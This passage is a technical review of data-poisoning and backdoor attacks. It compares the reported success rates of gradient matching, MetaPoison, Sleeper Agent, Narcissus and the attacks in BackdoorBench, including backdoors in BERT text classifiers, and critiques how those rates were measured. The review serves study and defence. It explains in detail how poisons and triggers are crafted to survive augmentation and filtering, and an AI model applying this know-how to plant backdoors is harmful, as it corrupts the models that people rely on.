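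Using only two steps saves time and may also improve the attack. Huang, Geiping and colleagues argue that following one training run for longer would fit the poisons to that run's random choices, and that numerical errors grow with every step.

The attack was still slow. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor, even with a small network. Both steps process clean images as well as poisons, so the running time grows with the size of the whole dataset. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one processor, compared with less than four hours for gradient matching. Several people worked on both attacks, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long the first one took.

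MetaPoison's standard victim is a six-layer network trained for 200 passes without data augmentation. The attack limits its perturbations to 8/255 and also shifts the image's colours slightly. The 43% in the table above comes from ResNet-18 victims that did use augmentation, so MetaPoison kept a good part of its effect in conditions that had almost stopped the older attacks.

### How gradient matching works

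A gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise for a slight increase in each of the network's weights. Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction.

If the attacker could add the frog to the training set with the label "ship", the frog's gradient would teach the network the wrong answer. The clean-label rule forbids this, so Geiping and colleagues alter photographs of ships until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. In the notation used earlier, with $P$ poisons, the attacker minimizes

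$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)\Big\rangle}{\Big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big\|\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)\Big\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ of an ordinary trained network fixed and changes only the pixels, within the bound.

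Suppose a network has just two weights, and the gradient for calling the frog a ship is (3, 4). The unaltered ships have a combined gradient of (4, −3). The two are at right angles, so a small training step on the ships barely changes the loss for the frog. The attacker then alters the ships until their combined gradient is (6, 2.5). The cosine is now

$$\frac{3\times6+4\times2.5}{5\times6.5}\approx0.86,$$

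and a training step of size 0.01 on the ships lowers the loss for calling the frog a ship by about 0.28, although every ship still has its correct label.

Gradient matching suits victims who train from scratch because each training step on one of its poisons can move the network toward the wrong answer. The gradient also covers the weights in every layer, not just the features that reach the last one. Training every layer on a Feature Collision poison, by contrast, tends to undo its effect.

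Geiping and colleagues prove a condition under which the attack makes progress. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the whole training set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the loss for giving the target the attacker's label, and $\gamma$ the angle between their gradients. If $C$ limits how fast the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can change, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k})-\alpha\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma+\alpha^2C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

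The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha\,C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|<\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma.$$

The published statement of the result swaps the two gradient lengths, but the proof leads to this condition. If the angle stays safely below 90 degrees and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss as well as the victim's.

The proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights. The alignment is not guaranteed to carry over to a network with different starting weights. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment in a ResNet-18 and found that the average cosine similarity stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean data.

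### What augmentation, restarts and extra networks add

To prepare the poisons for the victim's crops and flips, Geiping and colleagues shift, crop and sometimes flip each one at random every time they adjust it. They calculate the pixel changes through that transformation, so the poison has to work in many positions. They tested this on ResNet-18 victims with a 1% budget and a bound of 16/255:

| Networks used to make the poisons | Augmentation while making them | Augmentation by the victim | Success rate |
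|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% ± 12.3 |
| 8 | no | listed as "no" | 78.8% ± 11.8 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.3% ± 6.1 |

The first two rows show that crops and flips removed two thirds of the newer attack's successes, consistent with the Maryland study's finding. The last row shows that the attacker can recover nearly all of those successes by preparing for augmentation.

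The row with eight networks probably contains a mistake, because if its victims didn't use augmentation, adding seven networks lowered the attack's success rate from 100%. Geiping and colleagues also describe their augmentation as a replacement for the eight networks that takes less compute, which makes sense only if the victims in that row used augmentation too. In that case, using eight networks instead of one raised the success rate from about 33% to 79%. The difference between 79% and 91% is within the margin of error.

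The full attack starts from eight different random changes to the base images and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. Geiping and colleagues report that these restarts help, especially with several networks, but their ablation tables don't isolate the gain. The success rate fell to 40% when they used 50 rounds of adjustment instead of 250, and to 61% when they matched the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. They explain that gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so a poison can't match them at every stage.

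### How large is 0.1% of ImageNet?

Geiping and colleagues report that their attack compromises a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet when the attacker changes only 0.1% of the images, each by at most 8/255. They give no success rate for this result in the text, and their chart comparing network designs uses a looser bound of 16/255. For ResNet-18, they report a success rate of 80% with 0.05% of the images changed and a bound of 8/255. That test had ten targets with one victim each, so the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

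ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.1% of the data is about the size of an average class. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. To have an otter classified as a Labrador retriever, the attacker would therefore alter roughly as many images as there are Labradors in the dataset. Even the 0.05% budget covers about half a class, which is several times as many images as the largest single source supplied in Schwarzschild and colleagues' Google Images count.

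The ImageNet result shows that the method works on a large dataset and larger photographs, which nobody had shown before for a clean-label attack on a network trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence that someone who controls a few websites could carry out such an attack.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which images the victim will use. Geiping and colleagues removed half of the victim's training images at random, poisons included, and the attack still worked in all five runs. With 70% removed, it worked in three of five. But the poisons' share of the data stayed about the same, so this test doesn't show what happens when the victim picks up only a few poisoned images.

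### Why did the benchmark find only 45%?

The attack's success rate of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is twice the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues found on ResNet-18 in the Maryland benchmark. (Its lower scores on MobileNetV2 and VGG11 measure something else, because the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18.)

The benchmark halves the bound, from 16/255 to 8/255. It also trains its victims for 200 passes through the data instead of 40, and they reach about 95% accuracy instead of 92%. The choice of targets could matter too, since the 90% comes from only ten images. If about 17% of random targets were hard to attack, as in Xu and colleagues' airplane test, a random set of ten would include none of them about 15% of the time.

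Geiping and colleagues also ran their attack on the benchmark themselves. They report the same 45% and 8% for ResNet-18 and VGG11, but 36% for MobileNetV2 instead of 25%. Each paper's average matches its own three scores, so the discrepancy isn't a simple typing error. Perhaps one group retrained the MobileNetV2 victims, but neither paper explains the difference.

### Re-runs by other groups

The Maryland benchmark isn't a fully independent test of gradient matching, because Tom Goldstein is an author of both papers. Better evidence comes from researchers who test defences, since they have to measure each attack on an undefended victim first. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed the benchmark's protocol for this attack but also tried looser bounds. All the victims in this table are ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons:

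| Who ran the test | Bound | Passes through the data | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 16/255 | 40 | 80, on 10 targets | 90% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8/255 | 200 | 100 | 45% |
| Han and colleagues | 8/255 | 200 | 20 | 75% |
| Han and colleagues | 16/255 | 200 | 20 | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 22/255 | 200 | 20 | 100% |

At a bound of 16/255, the original success rate held even when victims trained five times as long, so the longer training is unlikely to explain the benchmark's low score. The tighter bound may explain part of it. Tightening the bound lowered Han and colleagues' success rate by 20 points, although the standard error of that difference is 11 points.

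At 8/255, they still found a higher success rate than Schwarzschild and colleagues, 75% against 45%. The gap is almost three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Both tests used the same victim design, budget, bound and number of passes, and it isn't clear what else caused the difference.

In another independent test, Xu and colleagues found an average success rate of 79% for airplanes on ResNet-18, again closer to the original rate than to the benchmark's. They also tested victims with a VGG-13 network, and the attack succeeded in about 68% of trials on a mix of easy, medium and hard targets. Gradient matching can therefore work against VGG networks, and the benchmark's rate on VGG11 was probably only 8% because the attacker and victim used different network designs.

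Han and colleagues' results with defences suggest that the attack is still sensitive to details of training. At 8/255, one filter removed an average of 205 images, only 19 of them poisons. The other 481 poisons stayed in the training set, yet the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The victims' accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%. Losing 205 of 50,000 images should hardly affect accuracy, so something else about the training probably changed too, and that change may have weakened the attack more than the filter did.

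Their own defence removed 482 of the 500 poisons, but it starts with a few examples that an expert has already checked, including two confirmed poisons. Without such help, poisons of this kind are hard to find. When Geiping and colleagues tried to filter out unusual images, they removed 248 poisons where random removal would have caught 200.

### Bullseye Polytope sometimes works from scratch

Bullseye Polytope is a transfer-learning attack that adjusts the poisons until the average of their features matches the target's. This keeps the target away from the edge of the polytope, where Convex Polytope tends to leave it. Aghakhani and colleagues report an average gain over Convex Polytope of 26.75% when the victim retrains all the layers and 7.44% when the victim retrains only the last.

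Bullseye Polytope is also much faster than Convex Polytope because it fixes the poisons' weights in advance. Convex Polytope needed 17 hours for five poisons, and finding those weights took about 15 of them. With ten poisons and 800 rounds, Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took seven.

Han and colleagues repeated the Maryland benchmark's from-scratch test on TinyImageNet, where this attack had unexpectedly succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. With the same network architecture and number of poisons, it succeeded in 6 of 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the earlier success seems to be real.

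The budget in both tests was 250 images. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the attacker altered half of one class, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 test. This larger share can't be the whole explanation, because when Xu and colleagues allowed only 50 poisons on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's average success rate still ranged from 34% to 75% across small groups of targets. Gradient matching did about equally well on the same groups.

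On CIFAR-10, the attack seems to work only on targets that clean networks classify inconsistently. Xu and colleagues found that, with VGG-13 victims, it succeeded about two thirds of the time on the least consistently classified airplanes, almost never on middling ones, and never on the most consistently classified. A random sample contains few images of the first kind, which would explain the benchmark's average of 2.3%. This explanation doesn't hold for TinyImageNet, where the attack also worked on the most consistently classified targets. All three successful tests there used a VGG-16, and nobody seems to have checked whether another architecture would give the same result.

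### Sleeper Agent and Narcissus

Gradient matching also works for backdoors. In Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues match the poisons' gradient to the one that would train a network to mislabel images carrying the trigger. As in the Hidden Trigger Backdoor, the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker also selects which images to poison, and retrains the substitute network while making the poisons so that the poisons don't depend on a single set of weights.

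This removes the need for a fixed extractor, but the attack's success rate averaged only 4.2% in Xiang and colleagues' test with ordinary photographs. That test was difficult for the attack because it used an invisible trigger and some small datasets. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect a high success rate outside the conditions for which Souri and colleagues designed the attack.

In Narcissus, the attacker trains a network on a public collection of other images, adds examples of the class that the victim's model should output, and searches for a trigger pattern that pushes any image strongly toward that class. Unlike the Clean-Label Backdoor's arbitrary patch, this trigger already resembles a feature a network would use to recognize the class. It also covers the whole image, so cropping can't remove all of it.

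Han and colleagues tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 using the attack's original code and default settings. The attacker poisoned 10% of one class, or 1% of the training set. The victim ResNet-18 networks were trained from scratch for 100 epochs with crops and flips. Over ten runs, the attack had a 91.2% success rate on the 9,000 test images from other classes. In the Maryland benchmark, the Clean-Label Backdoor used the same number of poisons and never succeeded on ResNet-18.

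Most of the successes seem to have depended on the poisoned training data, although a trigger this strong might fool a network without it. The success rate fell to 4% when the researchers filtered the training set with a method called activation clustering.

Narcissus averaged only 25.3% in Xiang and colleagues' test. The datasets and the visibility of the trigger differed, so this doesn't contradict the 91.2% result on CIFAR-10, but that one result isn't enough to predict the attack's success elsewhere.

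Choosing the right images to poison can also make much simpler triggers more effective. Han and colleagues tested Wicked Oddities, a method that leaves the trigger unchanged and selects the images on which the trigger should have the most effect. With the same 1% budget, it reached a 90% success rate with a plain patch and 94% with each of two other triggers. Turner and colleagues' plain patches, placed without such selection, had barely worked.

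### Victims with an unknown network

Gradient matching doesn't need the victim's weights, but it still depends heavily on the network's design. Geiping and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence in the Maryland benchmark by making the poisons on several networks:

| Networks used to make the poisons | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
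| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Using three more networks of the same design did not improve the attack on VGG11. Including VGG11 among the attacker's networks raised the success rate against it from 8% to 35%, with little loss against the other designs. An attacker can therefore prepare for several likely designs at once. However, the last row doesn't measure transfer to an unknown design, because the attacker used all three of the victims' designs.

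To test their attack on an unknown network, Geiping and colleagues used Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on uploaded images without revealing how. They uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a 0.1% budget and a very loose bound of 32/255, and had the service train five models. One model ranked the attacker's label first, and all five ranked it in their top five. The test shows that some of the effect carries over, but with only one target it can't show how often an attack would succeed.

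The attacker still has to choose the target image in advance, and each extra target uses up part of the poisoning budget. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one image to 65% for two and 36% for four. Poisoning 4% raised the rate for four targets to only 65%.

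## Later benchmarks of backdoor attacks and of poisoned language models

Both backdoor attacks in the Maryland study keep every label correct. Many other backdoor attacks change labels, and in some, the attacker also runs the victim's training. When another group re-ran such attacks under common conditions, most success rates stayed high. But the attackers often had far larger poisoning budgets than the Maryland benchmark allows, and the group had tuned some of the attacks to match their published success rates.

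### Eight attacks on five networks

Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *BackdoorBench* (2022), tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They used five network designs and poisoned 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. Testing each poisoned model with nine defences and with none gave 8,000 combinations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the benchmark to 12 attacks, 16 defences and 11,492 combinations, on the same datasets but with four networks, including a vision transformer. A full grid would have had 15,360 combinations even without counting undefended models, so they evidently skipped some.

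| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Who runs the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White 3-by-3 patch in one corner | changed | victim |
| Blended | Faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image | changed | victim |
| LF | Smooth pattern over the whole image | changed | victim |
| SSBA | Hidden text string, which alters each image differently | changed | victim |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Patch on images made hard to classify | correct | victim |
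| SIG | Wavy stripes over the whole image | correct | victim |
| Input-aware | A different generated pattern for each image | changed | attacker |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | changed | attacker |

The 2022 paper credits the Clean-Label Backdoor to Shafahi and colleagues, who invented Feature Collision. But the settings match the attack by Turner and colleagues, whom the 2024 version cites instead.

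Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, list the success rates against undefended victims. These are the rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned, rounded to whole percentages:

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 | DenseNet-161 | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 96% | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Blended | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% |
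| LF | 99% | 94% | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| SSBA | 98% | 92% | 85% | 84% | 24% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 100% | 97% | 99% | 78% | 2% |
| SIG | 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 98% | 95% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| WaNet | 90% | 89% | 71% | 74% | 8% |

No attack falls below 70% on the first four networks. These networks were trained from scratch, and in that setting the four older attacks almost never worked in the Maryland benchmark.

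EfficientNet-B3 is the exception. BadNets drops by 85 points on this network, as much as in the worst cases in the Maryland study. But the network classified only 64.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly even when trained on clean data, because Wu and colleagues used the same basic training for every design. A network that learns to recognize photographs this poorly may also fail to learn a nine-pixel patch. The classifier is too inaccurate to deploy, so the drop is weak evidence about whether a well-trained EfficientNet would resist the attack.

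Even on this network, the three attacks that add a fixed pattern to the whole image (Blended, LF and SIG) succeeded at least 80% of the time. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, strengthen backdoors. They had noticed that some triggers worked less well on a VGG network, which lacks these connections. But EfficientNet-B3 also has residual connections, and four of the eight attacks did far worse on it than on VGG-19.

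Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the six attacks they tested succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. These backdoors therefore work both when a model is trained from scratch and in transfer learning, while Feature Collision and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor lose most of their effect when the victim's model doesn't use the attacker's feature extractor.

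### From 50 poisons to 5,000

A 10% budget is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, ten times what the Maryland benchmark allows. Wu and colleagues also give the rates for smaller budgets for three of the attacks, all of which change labels. The victim is the PreAct-ResNet18:

| Share poisoned | Poisons | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% | 35.7% |
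| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% | 73.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

With 50 poisons, BadNets and SSBA don't work at all, but Blended, one of the oldest backdoor attacks, already succeeds more than half the time. In the Maryland benchmark, the Clean-Label Backdoor used 500 poisons and never succeeded on a ResNet-18.

Most of these rates come from a single training run each, but Wu and colleagues repeated the PreAct-ResNet18 tests with five random seeds, and the results hardly varied when the victim had no defence.

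As with the language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisons seems to matter more than their share. BadNets failed when 0.1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but with the same share of ImageNet it succeeded 75.9% of the time. That share of ImageNet is about 1,300 images, and 500 poisoned images gave almost the same success rate on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because ImageNet's photographs are larger and the patch may have been larger too. BadNets did worse on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs but recovered on TinyImageNet, for which Wu and colleagues enlarged the patch.

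TrojanZoo, a similar toolkit that Pang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, has eight attacks and 14 defences. According to Wu and colleagues, its analysis covers the effects of a trigger's size and transparency. In their own test of patch size, a label-changing attack often succeeded with very small triggers. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a patch of one white pixel succeeded 64.6% of the time on the PreAct-ResNet18, a 2-by-2 patch 90.2% and a 5-by-5 patch 97.9%. On the traffic signs, a single pixel succeeded 92.3% of the time.

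### When the attacker poisons a whole class

The two clean-label attacks take all their poisons from one class of 5,000 images, so a 10% budget on CIFAR-10 uses up the entire class.

The PreAct-ResNet18 attacked by the Clean-Label Backdoor classified 93.3% of clean test images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 84.6% at a 10% rate. This drop of about nine points is close to the share of one class in the test set, which suggests that the network recognized that class by the trigger alone, as in Borgnia and colleagues' test with a plain patch. SIG had the same effect.

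A plain patch does about as well as the Clean-Label Backdoor when every image of the class has the patch. The Clean-Label Backdoor's near-perfect score at 10% is therefore not evidence that its special step, making the images hard to classify, helps.

A 5% budget still covers half the class, but it separates the attacks better:

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18, 5% poisoned | VGG-19, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
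| BadNets | 89% | 94% |
| Blended | 100% | 98% |
| LF | 98% | 86% |
| SSBA | 95% | 81% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 100% | 43% |
| SIG | 97% | 97% |
| Input-aware | 90% | 72% |
| WaNet | 86% | 4% |

Changing the network cut the Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate by more than half, while BadNets, which also uses a small patch, did slightly better. SIG's success rate didn't change, although it also keeps the correct labels. Its stripes cover the whole image and change pixels by up to 40/255, five times the bound in the Maryland benchmark. So an attack that keeps the correct labels isn't necessarily fragile if the attacker can use a trigger this strong and poison half of a class.

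The poisoned class may also explain a result that puzzled Wu and colleagues: two attacks were much easier to remove when more of the training set was poisoned. One of their defences fine-tunes the victim model on clean images, 5% of the training data. After this fine-tuning, the Clean-Label Backdoor had a success rate of 96.3% when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but only 11.3% when 10% was. For SIG, the rates were 96.4% and 2.4%.

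They explain that the more heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. They report that it classified 92% of the fine-tuning images correctly, against 99% for the other network. Most of the errors were probably clean images of the poisoned class, which the network had never seen without the trigger. Fine-tuning had to teach it what those images look like, and this removed its reliance on the trigger. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 84.6% to 90.8%, which fits this account. The account is incomplete, because fine-tuning also removed the Input-aware backdoor much more thoroughly at 10%, and that attack doesn't poison a whole class.

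### Did the victims crop and flip their images?

Data augmentation had almost stopped the one-corner Clean-Label Backdoor, so it matters whether these victim models were trained with it. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they trained every model without additions such as augmentation. In 2024, however, Wu and colleagues explained that networks learn the BadNets patch slowly because it is too small to withstand augmentation during training.

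The later description is probably right, at least for CIFAR-10. The PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.9% accuracy on clean data in the first version and 93.7% in the second. In the Maryland study, a ResNet-18 reached this accuracy only when trained with crops and flips.

Wu and colleagues also tested moving the BadNets patch after training. Victim models trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Horizontal flips during training would produce this pattern, since they move the patch from left to right but never from top to bottom. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, which would make sense if training flipped only the CIFAR-10 images, but the researchers don't mention this.

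If the victims were trained with data augmentation, BadNets succeeded three quarters of the time with 500 poisons in conditions very close to the Maryland benchmark's. The BadNets patch was smaller than the benchmark's 5-by-5 patch, but it was pure white instead of faint, and its poisons were mislabeled.

### Were the published rates really put to the test?

High attack success rates in BackdoorBench are weaker support for the original papers than they seem. Wu and colleagues used a paper's recommended settings when it gave them. Otherwise, they searched for settings that gave results comparable to the published ones on the same dataset, with a similar network and the same share of poisoned data, and kept those settings for all the other tests. This is a sensible way to check that an attack works before changing the conditions, much like the rebuilt experiments in the Maryland study. But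 the search partly guarantees agreement in the original setting, so results on other networks, datasets and poisoning budgets are a better test of the attacks.

The selection of attacks also favours those whose results replicate. Wu and colleagues included only methods that were easy to implement and reproduce, and left out those with too many settings or too much randomness in their results. An attack whose published success rate depended on a lucky choice of settings might well have been excluded.

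*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes 122,236 experiments on defences, run with the BackdoorBench toolkit and its default attack settings. The researchers left out LIRA, an attack in which the attacker controls the victim's training, because it performed poorly in their first experiments. They don't report its success rates in those experiments, and the poor results could be due to the toolkit's version of LIRA rather than the attack itself. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of defences, but readers who want to know which attacks still work need the failed results too.

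The high rates above for the Clean-Label Backdoor in BackdoorBench come from 2,500 and 5,000 poisons. Turner and colleagues reported their rates for 75, so the results at these larger budgets don't test the published claim.

The success rates of WaNet and Input-aware varied even though the attacker runs the training in both. WaNet's rate on VGG-19 fell from 89% to 4% when its poisoning budget fell from 10% to 5%. Input-aware succeeded 98% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 in the main test, but 89% of the time in a test of its settings that apparently included the same configuration.

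The training schedule may partly explain these results. Wu and colleagues list 100 passes through the data for CIFAR-10, but for these two attacks they list cuts in the victim's learning rate after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes. If training stopped at 100, the learning rate never fell, which tends to make networks less accurate and less stable. The VGG-19 attacked by Input-aware with 10% of the data poisoned reached only 77.7% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the one attacked by BadNets. The two attacks may therefore be more dependable than they appear here. The other six attacks used a different schedule, so this problem doesn't affect them.

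### Text classifiers and generative models

Wu and colleagues also re-ran two published attacks on BERT, a language model that they trained to sort texts into categories. LWS replaces words with others of similar meaning, and HiddenKiller rewrites sentences to give them a particular grammatical structure. Both change the labels of the poisoned texts, so that the rewording itself becomes the trigger. The success rate is the share of reworded test texts to which the model gives the attacker's label. With 5% of the training texts poisoned, the results were:

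| Dataset | LWS | HiddenKiller |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative) | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| OLID (posts, offensive or not) | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| AG News (four news topics) | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Some of these successes are ordinary classification errors. When there are only two categories, any misclassified text from the other category gets the attacker's label. BERT misclassified about 18% of clean texts in OLID, but such errors can't account for success rates above 97%.

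A defence called ONION, which removes words that look out of place, left attack success rates between 68% and 97%. Neither attack adds an odd word, so ONION has little to remove.

These re-runs of earlier attacks succeeded, but they used only one model and one share of poisoned data, so they can't show how much the attacks depend on the victim model. BERT also only chooses a label here. The tests on models that write text, such as Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 documents, mostly measured new attacks that the researchers had designed themselves, which have no earlier success rates to compare against. Hu and colleagues come closest to re-testing an earlier attack on such models, but they changed the attacker's goal.

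### Why changed labels make a trigger easy to learn

A simple model with invented numbers shows why BadNets can work where a clean-label patch fails. Suppose a network computes a score

$$s=q+aw$$

and outputs "ship" when $s$ is positive. Here $q$ is the evidence from the photograph itself, $a$ is the strength of the trigger (zero if the image has none), and $w$ is the weight that the network gives to the trigger, which starts at zero. With the usual logistic loss, a training image labeled "ship" raises $w$ at a rate proportional to

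$$\frac{a}{1+e^{\,q+aw}}.$$

Suppose an ordinary ship has $q=3$ and an ordinary frog has $q=-3$. The model classifies a frog with a full-strength trigger ($a=1$) as a ship at test time only if $w$ exceeds 3.

| Poison labeled "ship" | $q$ | Push on $w$ at the start | Push when $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched ship (correct label) | 3 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Patched frog (changed label) | −3 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
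| Patched ship made hard to classify | −1 | 0.731 | 0.119 |

The patched ship hardly affects $w$ because the network already classifies it correctly. The patched frog pushes $w$ up 20 times as hard as the ship at the start, and about 200 times as hard by the time $w$ reaches 3. Only the trigger connects the frog to its label, so the network has to keep raising $w$ to fit it. The last row shows the idea behind the Clean-Label Backdoor, which recovers much of this effect without a wrong label. How far the attack can lower $q$ depends on the perturbation bound and on whether the same images are hard for the victim's network to classify.

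A faint trigger weakens the attack during both training and testing. The Maryland benchmark lets a patch change a pixel by at most 8, while a full-strength patch might change it by 128, so $a=1/16$. Each poison's first update to $w$ is then a sixteenth as large, and at test time the faint trigger adds a sixteenth as much to the score for a given $w$. The combined effect is 256 times smaller. An attacker who uses the full-strength patch at test time avoids the second reduction, which helps explain why this worked so well for Turner and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with Blended. Victims trained with a weak trigger also responded to a stronger one, but those trained with a strong trigger didn't easily respond to a weaker one.

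Clean images have $a=0$, so they neither raise nor lower $w$. This is why extra clean data dilutes backdoors less than it dilutes triggerless attacks.

Fixing $q$ from the start is an important oversimplification in the model. A network trained from scratch starts with no evidence about anything, so a correctly labelled patched ship initially affects $w$ as much as a relabelled frog does. The ship's influence fades only as the network learns what ships look like. The network therefore has to learn a clean-label trigger before it learns the class, and how easily that happens depends on the victim network.

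The training curves in BackdoorBench fit this picture. For most of the attacks that Wu and colleagues examined, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and more so with stronger triggers and larger budgets. They attribute this partly to the agreement between the poisons' gradients, which they measured for each weight as

$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{(\text{mean gradient})^2}{\text{variance of the gradient}},$$

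the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. Poisons all pull the network toward the same label, so their gradients agree more than those of clean images, which pull toward many labels. BadNets was the exception, and its poisons could even be slower to learn than ordinary photographs. With wrong labels, a slow start doesn't matter much, because the poisons keep pushing until the network fits them. A small patch on correctly labelled ships has no such second chance, whereas SIG's stripes are easy to pick up early.

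Even linear classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks, can learn the simplest triggers. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white 3-by-3 square in the corner of small grey images of digits and clothes, and changed the labels. The attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time on two linear classifiers and a random forest (a large set of decision trees). They poisoned at least 5% of the 8,000 images, used one random seed, and didn't repeat any published experiment, so their results don't test earlier claims. The digit images have black corners, so a linear classifier can give the trigger's nine pixels almost any weight without making mistakes on clean images.

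Attacks that pair wrong labels with a strong, fixed pattern over the whole image therefore depend least on the victim's setup. Small patches with wrong labels come next, since they need a few hundred poisons and a network that trains properly. A clean-label patch also needs the victim to learn it early, and a hidden trigger or a triggerless attack needs the victim's features or gradients to resemble the attacker's.

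The more reliable attacks, however, require more control over the data. BadNets and Blended rely on wrong labels, so an attacker who posts doctored pictures for others to label can't use them. These attacks become realistic when the victim downloads a dataset with its labels or takes the labels from text that the attacker wrote. Even then, the victim can look for the wrong labels, and poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 leaves about 500 of them.
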